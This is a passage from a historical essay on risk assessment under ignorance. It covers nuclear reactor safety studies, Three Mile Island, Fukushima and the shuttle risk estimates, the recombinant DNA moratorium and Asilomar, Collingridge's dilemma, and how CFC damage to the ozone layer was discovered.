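Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower limit was absurd, and nobody had a reason to think that the truth lay midway between the lower and upper limits on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same limits would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the procedure's result. The reviewers would have preferred a range to a single number here.

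The reviewers did not object to expert opinion as such. They pointed out that the final odds in horse racing are only the opinions of handicappers and gamblers, yet over many races they match the results closely. Engineers who have watched thousands of valves may be just as good at judging valves. The reviewers were more worried about parts with no record of failure, such as the steel vessel that holds the core. Racing odds are reliable because gamblers can check their predictions against frequent results, and engineers had no such practice with reactor vessels.

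The reviewers also considered what engineers call the completeness problem, which is that no method can show that analysts have listed every path to an accident. They accepted that a complete list was impossible, but disagreed about whether the missing paths were likely to add much to the risk. Some noted that in the three years since the study appeared, nobody had found a new path that would double the estimated risk. They added that reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough for near-accidents of unknown kinds to start appearing if the study had missed many serious paths. They concluded that unlisted paths might raise the total risk by a small multiple at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a physicist, doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by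 experience.

The argument from experience had some force, but several hundred reactor-years is a short time in which to look for an accident that might happen once in several thousand. The argument also depends on people recognising near-accidents. The reviewers thought Browns Ferry might be an exception to their claim that no unexpected warnings had appeared.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against using the study's absolute figures uncritically. It did not reject the method, but a senior official later recalled that the decision had a chilling effect on the staff. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock writes that probabilistic risk assessment was then dead for two months.

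### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps in a secondary cooling system at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators were afraid of filling the system completely with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was above the water for long periods, and part of it melted.

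The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not interfered with the pumps. It put much of the blame on the people who had trained and equipped the operators. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. Almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the buildings. One projection was 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the 2 million people living within 50 miles, so there may have been none.

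The mistake should not have surprised anyone, because a similar one had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. That plant also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, the same kind of valve had stuck open, and the operators had also interfered with the emergency pumps. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memorandum urging the company to send out clear instructions, but it did not send any before the accident. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company had also noticed the danger. Of the four ways of not knowing, this case belongs to the one in which someone knows about a danger but others do not listen.

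The Three Mile Island accident restored the reputation of the Reactor Safety Study, which had warned about both small leaks and operator error. The President's Commission concluded that, on the study's figures, such an accident should have been expected in the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run. That seems inconsistent with the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives only a 2% chance of a melt in 400. The commissioners presumably meant the leak rather than the melting of the fuel, since nobody yet knew how much had melted.

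Bartel is more careful about what the team foresaw. The pressurised-water reactor they had analysed, at Surry in Virginia, came from a different manufacturer. They had recognised that a small leak could lead to core damage, but had not listed a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed. Such an omission can outweigh everything else in the calculation, even if every number already in the trees is exactly right. In the example of the two valves, suppose the operators wrongly shut off the emergency water after 1 leak in 100. The chance of having no emergency water then rises from 2 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the chance of a core melt rises about fiftyfold, to 1 in 10,000 reactor-years.

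People can also make a reactor safer than the calculation suggests. At Browns Ferry, the operators made emergency repairs while many of their instruments were not working, and shut the reactors down. The study could not allow for this kind of improvisation, which Lewis and colleagues considered a major reason its estimates might be too high.

### Comparing the forecasts with the record

By 2011, reactors had run long enough for a rough comparison between the calculated chance of an accident and the actual record. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, count 3 to 5 cases of core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The cases are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Fukushima counts as one case or three, because three reactors melted down there. Calculations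 for individual plants usually put the chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Even at 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cases would have been only 1 to 1.5.

Three cases when 1 or 1.5 were expected is weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong. If cases occur independently, three or more would happen by chance 8% to 19% of the time. Using Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000 lowers that chance to between 1% and 4%, but he calculated his figure for American reactors. Five cases would seem to be much stronger evidence of error, but three of the five came from one tsunami, and treating them as independent repeats the mistake about the two valves. The discrepancy is more serious for large releases of radioactivity. Sornette and colleagues calculate that typical estimates imply about 0.1 such releases, but they count two to four. They warn that so few accidents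 cannot support a firm conclusion.

People also disagree about which accidents to count. Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike the reactors for which Western engineers had made their calculations. Leaving it out seems reasonable, but then the years that it and its sister reactors ran safely must be left out too. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer describes how experts defend risk calculations after an accident. They say that the reactor was of another type, that its owners had broken the rules, or that engineers have since corrected the fault. Any of these may be true, but if every accident is treated as an exception, none can count against the calculations. It would be fairer to agree on the rules for counting before the next accident.

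Sornette and colleagues tried to compensate for the small number of major accidents by including lesser ones. They used a list of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The losses followed a power law, in which the share of incidents costing at least *S* is proportional to 1/*S*^0.7. Incidents costing at least ten times as much are therefore about a fifth as common. With an exponent below 1, the few largest events account for most of the damage, and the average loss tends to keep growing as the record gets longer, so the average so far is a poor guide to expected harm.

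On this evidence, incidents costing more than a billion dollars happen about 100 times as often as the older risk studies predicted. The comparison is loose, because the list covers all kinds of nuclear facilities while the predictions were for 100 power reactors. A second finding depends less on those predictions: after Chernobyl the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but the proportion that became very costly did not detectably change. Engineers had apparently improved more at preventing incidents than at keeping them from getting worse.

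### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The operators at the Fukushima Daiichi power station followed their emergency procedures and had emergency power to cool the cores. Then the tsunami arrived, the emergency power began to fail, and three reactors melted down.

Risk analysts already knew that losing all power could melt a core. Rasmussen's team had identified it as an important sequence in 1975, although the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. By 1990 the NRC had also analysed accidents that begin with earthquakes and floods. Analysts were therefore not ignorant of the possible outcome. But Sornette and colleagues point out that analysts normally assess one reactor at a time and assume that its surroundings are in good order. A tsunami can strike every reactor on a site at once, along with the roads and power lines that rescuers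 would need. Engineers had thought much less about causes shared by several reactors than about common causes of failure within one.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, find a related weakness in the basic formula. Analysts multiply the rate of dangerous events by the fraction of time that the protection against them is out of order:

core damage frequency = λ × *p*

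Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and its backup generator is out of order 1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives one loss of all power in 1,000 years. This assumes that power cuts are no more likely when the generator is down. If the same careless maintenance causes both, a tenth of the power cuts might happen while the generator is down, and the plant would lose all power once in 100 years, ten times as often as calculated. The formula leaves out the covariance between the state of the protection and the rate of dangerous events.

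Wortman and colleagues conclude that calculated core damage frequencies are too optimistic for regulators to use. Their mathematics shows that the simple product can be wrong, but whether it is usually too low depends on how people run the plants. If managers never took a generator out of service in the storm season, for example, the product would tend to be too high. Operating records are too sparse to measure the effect, so a regulator who sees only the final figure cannot tell how far off it is or in which direction.

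### Two estimates for the space shuttle

NASA had adopted fault trees in the 1960s and then backed away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. In January 1986 it lost the shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked NASA staff how likely they had thought such a loss was. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that the managers' figure would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

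The managers' figure resembles General Electric's one in 400 trillion. No experience could have supported either number, and both came from people who wanted the machine to be safe enough. The engineers could do better without a complete list of failures, because they could start from how often rockets had failed before. Such a record gives only a rough figure, but it includes failures from causes that nobody had thought of. The AEC's contractor had used the same approach in the 1960s. His limit of one accident in 500 years looked alarming and useless at the time, but the record could support it.

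### What the calculations were good for

Wellock judges the Reactor Safety Study favourably. The AEC had commissioned it to confirm what its experts thought they knew, but it "revealed what they did not know". For example, the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor turned out to be a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the reactors that shared it, which was worth doing whether or not the figure of 1 in 20,000 was right.

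Downer, and Wortman and colleagues, criticise a different use of the method, which is to add up the risks and declare a reactor safe enough. Downer argues more broadly that nobody can test the total. Reactors do not run long enough to confirm such low probabilities, so confidence in the figure depends on the analysts' judgement that they have left out nothing important.

One can accept both verdicts, as Lewis and colleagues nearly did in 1978. They recommended the method for deciding which weaknesses to address first, but discouraged using the study to judge whether reactors were acceptable. If every estimate were ten times too low, the total would be wrong by the same factor, but the ranking of weaknesses would not change. A ranking can still omit weaknesses, however. The list for Surry had the check valve at the top and did not include operators turning off the emergency pumps.

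## Recombinant DNA and the problem of early control, 1973 to 1980

In July 1974, a month before Rasmussen's team released its draft on reactor accidents, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some of their experiments. The biologists could not tell whether the experiments were dangerous. They had no failure records from which to build a fault tree, because hardly anyone had done such experiments.

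The experiments used recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A scientist can take out a plasmid, cut it open with an enzyme, insert a piece of DNA from a frog or a virus, and put the plasmid back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the inserted DNA at less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, so the organism was still almost entirely a bacterium. But a single gene might be enough to make a harmless bacterium produce a toxin.

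### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, heard of the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg. Berg planned to put some of the DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the bacterium could carry tumour genes there. Pollack later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

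Polio vaccination had already provided some unplanned evidence about SV40 in people. Manufacturers had grown the vaccine in monkey cells, and around 1960 researchers discovered that some of it contained the virus. At a conference that Berg organised in January 1973, experts reported no sign of a change in cancer rates among several million people who had received the vaccine, though they needed a fuller study to be sure. One participant said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, objected that the people who died might have had no part in the research or the fame it brought.

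Meanwhile the technique was becoming much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, working in California, used a new enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so pieces from any two organisms can join. They combined two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Boyer described the result at a meeting in June 1973. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg.

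In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that can copy itself. The new DNA might spread widely because *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that useful research would have to wait. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write rules.

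They had no power to enforce any of this. Yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed the moratorium, including the many scientists who protested it.

### Asilomar

The international meeting the signatories had called for took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the participants, about 150 scientists from 13 countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists also attended, after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

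The participants knew much more about DNA than about disease. When one working group proposed elaborate restrictions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. Anderson and a colleague had brought evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on such calculations.

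Another working group listed three ways animal genes put into a bacterium might do harm. The genes might make the bacterium produce a toxin, make it more virulent or able to live in new places, or escape from it and infect a plant or animal. Finding out whether any of this could happen required the experiments that the group wanted to restrict. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who was there, later asked how anyone could have learned the truth without experimenting and taking at least a small risk.

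As a partial solution, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged his colleagues to work with bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. They could then learn from the experiments with less risk from an escape. By the next morning, a group of participants had sketched a design for a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria.

On the last evening, lawyers explained how the scientists might be sued and said that the government would want a say. This seems to have made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves, and the next day they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the full statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter of 1974. Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions, and Cohen complained that he could not support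 a text without seeing its wording.

### Matching the barrier to the danger

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, gave "ignorance" as their reason for caution. They proposed matching the strength of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. Because these estimates would be intuitive at first, they recommended starting with strict rules and changing them as people learned more.

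They had no probabilities, but they could roughly rank the experiments by risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature ranked lowest and normally required only ordinary good laboratory practice. DNA from cold-blooded animals usually ranked one level higher. DNA from mammals and birds ranked higher still because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Some experiments were to be postponed, such as those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

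NIH turned this into detailed rules for the research it funded and issued them in the summer of 1976. The rules defined four levels of physical containment. P1 was the standard of a hospital's microbiology laboratory. At P2, scientists did some of the work in safety cabinets. At P3, air flowed into the laboratory and not out of it. At P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

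There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant ordinary K-12. EK2 meant a weakened strain that might die in sunlight and need nutrients that are scarce in nature. No more than one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals. NIH specified both a physical and a biological level for each kind of experiment.

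One in 100 million sounds tiny, but a litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria. If all of it went down the drain, about 10,000 would survive:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10,000

If the physical barriers let out only a million bacteria, the expected number of survivors falls to 0.01. But as with the two valves in a reactor, a single cause can defeat both the physical and the biological barriers. If a careless technician lets an ordinary gut strain into the culture and also leaves a cabinet open, the plasmid may escape in bacteria that nobody has weakened.

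Some people thought even these rules were too lax. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records the objections of the biologist Robert Sinsheimer and the ethicist Daniel Callahan. Sinsheimer argued that modified organisms would eventually escape, and that people could not stop them from reproducing the way they could stop making the insecticide DDT. Callahan argued that scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do this research, so uncertainty should count in favour of caution. His position was close to the later precautionary principle.

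### The evidence and the easing of the rules

The most useful evidence concerned K-12. In June 1975 Anderson and his colleague William Smith published studies of how it fared in the human gut after people swallowed it. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The National Library of Medicine also describes the ordinary strain as unlikely to colonise the human bowel.

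Recombinant DNA research itself gave another reason for confidence. Biologists discovered that the genes of animals and plants are often interrupted by stretches of DNA that the cell has to edit out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so bacteria given a random piece of animal DNA were less likely to produce a toxin than people at Asilomar had feared.

NIH also supported experiments on the cancer-virus danger that had worried Pollack. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) tested the mouse virus polyoma. When they injected the viral DNA by itself, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the whole virus. When they fed the DNA to animals, none became infected, even at doses roughly a thousand or more times those needed to infect by injection. This was good evidence against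 infection through the gut by loose viral DNA, but it did not establish whether bacteria carrying such DNA could cause infection, or whether other viruses would behave the same way.

NIH first eased the rules substantially in December 1978, eighteen months after the Falmouth workshop. In between, it sent a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The new rules required less containment for most experiments, exempted some altogether and created a procedure for further changes. NIH then revised the rules about every three months, and by August 1982 it had exempted many more types of experiment.

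The polyoma paper appeared three months after the first easing, and NIH did not complete its formal risk-assessment plan until September 1979. The early changes therefore seem to have depended heavily on expert judgement about K-12. The 1974 letter had raised a broader issue, since its signatories had imagined scientists using all sorts of *E. coli* and plasmids that spread easily. By the end of 1979 Berg doubted that he would have raised the alarm in the same way if he had known that nearly everyone would use K-12.

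The historian Susan Wright doubts that evidence alone explains why the rules were relaxed. In *Molecular Politics*, which has a chapter on the "politics of risk assessment", she argues that considerable scientific uncertainty remained at the time. The technique's commercial promise was growing in the same years. Both explanations could be true, since anyone who wanted the rules relaxed for other reasons would have welcomed better evidence about K-12.

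### Disagreements about Asilomar

The National Library of Medicine presents the episode as a model of caution, in which scientists stopped voluntarily, wrote common rules, reassured the public and then moved ahead faster because the rules were settled. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the moratorium. Even with the moratorium, local councils and Congress spent years arguing over whether to restrict the research.

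Critics considered Asilomar a false alarm that delayed research. Anderson called the participants "innocents abroad" who were considering hazards not known to exist. According to Talbot, scientists had produced millions of bacterial clones containing recombinant DNA by 1983, and nobody had demonstrated any harm. Precautions could explain some of that record, but less of it as NIH relaxed them. "False alarm" seems a fair description for routine work with K-12, but not for everything on the list. Giving a known pathogen resistance to a useful antibiotic would be dangerous regardless of what scientists learned about K-12. The moratorium lasted seven months and the strict rules nearly four more years, though scientists still made bacteria produce human hormones in that time.

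Other critics object that the organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Containment guards against accidents but does not stop a government from developing a dangerous organism on purpose. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later suggested that the organisers should have sought out specialists in infectious disease, the environment and occupational health, though he admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the agenda.

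In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the question. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. Involving the public earlier might therefore have changed the safety rules very little. The board had no mandate to consider weapons or the ethics of human genetics, so we can't infer from its work how a wider debate on those would have ended.

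When scientists and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, they discussed much of what the first meeting had excluded, including weapons and organisms designed for release. Speakers admired the 1975 participants' willingness to stop work, but many doubted that a small group of specialists could settle such questions today. People now cite Asilomar as a precedent in many fields, including for pauses in AI training.

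The anniversary meeting also discussed a warning from December 2024, when an international group of scientists advised against creating mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right glove. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Unlike Berg's group, these scientists could describe in some detail how the harm might come about. Their warning also came at an earlier stage, because nobody could yet build such a bacterium, whereas laboratories in 1974 were already planning the experiments that worried Berg's group. They wanted nobody to make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that it was safe, and did not propose to resume work under containment after a few months. Testing a mirror bacterium the way K-12 was tested, by having people swallow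 it, would require making one first.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge published *The Social Control of Technology*, in which he argued that timing makes new technologies hard to govern. His argument has four steps:

1. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, because few people depend on it.
2. At that stage nobody can predict its harmful effects well enough to justify controls, because many effects depend on how people use it on a large scale.
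3. Once it is in wide use, the harmful effects become clear.
4. By then, businesses, jobs and habits have grown up around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

It follows that society can control a technology only before it knows which effects to control. For example, car exhaust would have been easy to regulate in 1900, but researchers did not trace Los Angeles smog to it until the 1950s, when millions of people relied on cars.

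Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people can correct, rather than to rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. They should choose options whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix, and they should keep alternatives available. Suppose a city can meet its electricity needs with one huge power station that takes ten years to build, or with ten small ones built a year apart. The huge one may be cheaper if everything goes well. But if the small stations' design has a fault, the city could discover it in the first one and change the other nine. Nobody has to guess the fault in advance, so the method offers some protection even against ignorance.

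This approach has limits, though. Flexibility costs money, and people have to recognise a mistake before they can correct it. Sinsheimer's objection to recombinant DNA is more serious. A laboratory can stop an experiment in an afternoon but cannot recall an organism that has established itself outside, so being able to abandon the technology is not enough when the harm may be irreversible. Biological containment addressed this problem better than any rule about when to stop, because it made an escaped organism less likely to establish itself.

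Recombinant DNA only partly fits the four steps. Control was easy at first, as Collingridge would expect, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on his dilemma, attributes this to public funding and a small community of researchers who knew one another. NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules, but it had no such power over private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so compliance by companies remained voluntary.

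It is less clear that the effects were unknowable at the start. Bacteriologists already knew a lot about how *E. coli* behaves in the gut, though nobody could have predicted everything the technique would do. A few more specialists in infection at Asilomar might have removed some of the ignorance, in line with Smithson's advice to spend time with people who know different things. The article makes the related point that new technologies often do harm through familiar processes that people can study separately.

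People could also learn more before the technology was widely used, by feeding K-12 to volunteers, injecting mice with viral DNA and doing the research under containment. This worked because most of the feared harms would show up in a single person's gut or a single mouse. These tests would have missed an effect that appeared only after years of large-scale use, such as a slow change in soil bacteria. The article therefore leaves open whether scientists managed the danger well or took an unsafe step and were lucky.

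The recombinant DNA case barely tested the claim that control becomes hard later. NIH had made its rules easy to revise, much as Collingridge recommended, but nearly all the important revisions relaxed containment. Nobody discovered a serious hazard after the biotechnology industry had grown up, so NIH never had to find out whether it could tighten the rules as easily as it had relaxed them.

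## CFCs and the ozone layer: a hazard nobody tested for, 1974 to 1987

Biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA before anyone had come to harm, and most of the dangers they feared did not appear. By contrast, people used chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) gases in refrigerators and spray cans for more than forty years before anyone gave a good reason to worry about the ozone layer.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, above the weather, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). It absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

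### The tests of 1930

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and two colleagues looked for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. They tried compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A guinea pig breathed the first sample and survived. Midgley later recalled that this was partly luck, because four of their five bottles of one ingredient were contaminated and would have produced a deadly gas. He thought they would have given up if they had opened one of those first.

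In 1930 Midgley presented a CFC to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. The United States Bureau of Mines exposed animals to high concentrations for weeks and found little harm. These tests correctly showed that CFCs do not burn and are not very poisonous in ordinary use. But as Wehling points out in *Why Science Does Not Know*, scientists in the relevant fields did not consider that the gases might rise to the stratosphere and break up there.

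Manufacturers praised CFCs for their stability, because a gas that reacts with almost nothing is unlikely to catch fire or poison anyone. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs. Rain does not wash them out and ordinary sunlight does not break them down, so most of what leaks from a refrigerator stays in the air until it drifts upwards.

The consequences follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose people release *R* tonnes a year and the average molecule lasts *T* years. After *t* years the air contains

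amount = *R* × *T* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

If *T* is 100 years, the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere is less than a tenth of its eventual level after ten years and a third after forty. If emissions then stop, half of the CFCs present at that point will still be there 69 years later. Any damage would therefore appear and end slowly, and a test lasting a few weeks could not have shown it.

### Molina and Rowland's chlorine cycle

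In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic with a very sensitive detector he had invented in 1957. He found traces wherever he looked, and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. He meant that they would not poison anyone, which was true at a few dozen parts per trillion.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gases would end up. He and Mario Molina looked for anything in the lower atmosphere that would remove them and found nothing important. In June 1974 they published the following account:

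1. Over years, air currents carry CFC molecules into the stratosphere. Above most of the ozone, strong ultraviolet radiation splits a chlorine atom (Cl) from the molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom is free again and attacks another ozone molecule.

The chlorine is a catalyst, so the reaction doesn't use it up. Each round turns one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, into ordinary oxygen. A chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that sinks and washes out in rain. If each atom had destroyed only one molecule, CFCs would have posed little danger, because the atmosphere holds about 3 billion tonnes of ozone and the world was then releasing less than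 a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

The manufacturers replied that this was an unproven theory. Nobody had yet measured chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere or detected any loss of ozone. Some defenders of CFCs also argued that volcanoes and sea salt put far more chlorine into the air. This objection was weaker, because most of that chlorine dissolves in rain before it can reach the stratosphere. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough. By the time a loss could be measured, decades of further loss would be unavoidable.

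Governments disagreed about whether to wait. Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries banned most CFC spray cans, which were easy to replace. Histories date the American ban to either 1977, when regulators proposed it, or 1978, as the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* does. In 1979 the European Community adopted only a voluntary limit on production. Refrigerators, foams and industrial cleaning still used CFCs almost everywhere.

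The forecasts kept changing. The American National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, as chemists found new reactions and remeasured old ones. A reader of the 1984 report would have thought the problem was going away. The size of the swings might have been a better guide than the latest figure, since each swing came from a reaction that the previous calculation had left out or got wrong.

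### The loss over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a fall in ozone over Halley Bay, where the survey had measured it since 1957. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. A hundred units would form a layer one millimetre thick if all the ozone overhead were brought down to sea level.

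No model had predicted the loss of a third of the ozone over one continent in one season. The models treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases, in which most of the chlorine is held in compounds that do not destroy ozone. But the Antarctic stratosphere is cold enough in winter for thin clouds to form. Over the next two years, chemists worked out that reactions on the surfaces of the cloud particles release the chlorine, which destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring. It does so through a different cycle from Molina and Rowland's, which needs free oxygen atoms, and these are scarce at that height.

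An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since late 1978. According to the scientists who ran the instruments, its software marked readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, contrary to the popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw them away. In 1984 the team noticed a large cluster of marked readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They compared these with figures from a ground station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone but later proved to be wrong. They had submitted a summary for a conference when the British paper appeared.

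So the evidence survived, but the software helped delay its discovery because somebody had decided in advance which values were believable. Farman also doubted his own low readings, and checked them with a second instrument. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented unusually low readings from another Antarctic station at a meeting in 1984, but he had no long record to compare them with and few people took notice.

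### The Montreal Protocol

In March 1985, two months before the British paper, twenty countries signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer. It committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFC use. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss, and some blamed changes in the winds. American research aircraft flying into the hole that same month found high chlorine monoxide where ozone was low, but the team announced its results only after the signing. The negotiators had agreed not to rely on the hole as evidence, and the protocol describes its controls as "precautionary measures". Even so, news of the hole very likely influenced the negotiators.

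The protocol required regular reviews of the science, and in 1990 its members agreed to end production of the main CFCs. NIH never had to tighten its rules on recombinant DNA in this way. The 1990 decision counts somewhat against Collingridge's claim that established technologies are slow and expensive to change. But a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to sell the substitutes. Mégie (2006) argues that earlier action would have prevented or shortened the damage at a modest extra cost.

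### What people could have known, and when

In 1930, nobody could have known that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Scientists knew the layer existed, and Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight creates it that year. But no instrument could detect the traces of CFCs that would build up in the atmosphere, and nobody had described a catalytic cycle that destroys ozone. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first credible warning to 1974 and treats the period before it as one of ignorance, though according to its preface, people may have missed earlier clues.

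"Nobody asked" seems a better description of the last few years before 1974. In 1970 Paul Crutzen had shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle, and people soon worried about the exhaust of supersonic airliners such as Concorde. Lovelock's measurements were available by 1973. Molina and Rowland answered the question within a few months of asking it. In 1972 DuPont had brought the manufacturers together to pay for research on what happened to the gases they released, but its stated concern was possible effects on plants and animals.

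After 1974 some people knew that CFCs might harm the ozone layer, but others only partly listened to them. In risk assessment terms, the harm had moved from ignorance to uncertainty. The Antarctic loss remained in the category of ignorance until measurements revealed it. Nobody seems to have deliberately concealed the hazard at any stage. Manufacturers disputed the evidence, but it was public.

CFCs had another effect that nobody had tested for. In 1975 Veerabhadran Ramanathan calculated that they trap heat and would warm the climate. By then people were examining the gases closely, and they found this second hazard within about a year of the threat to ozone.

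### How typical were CFCs?

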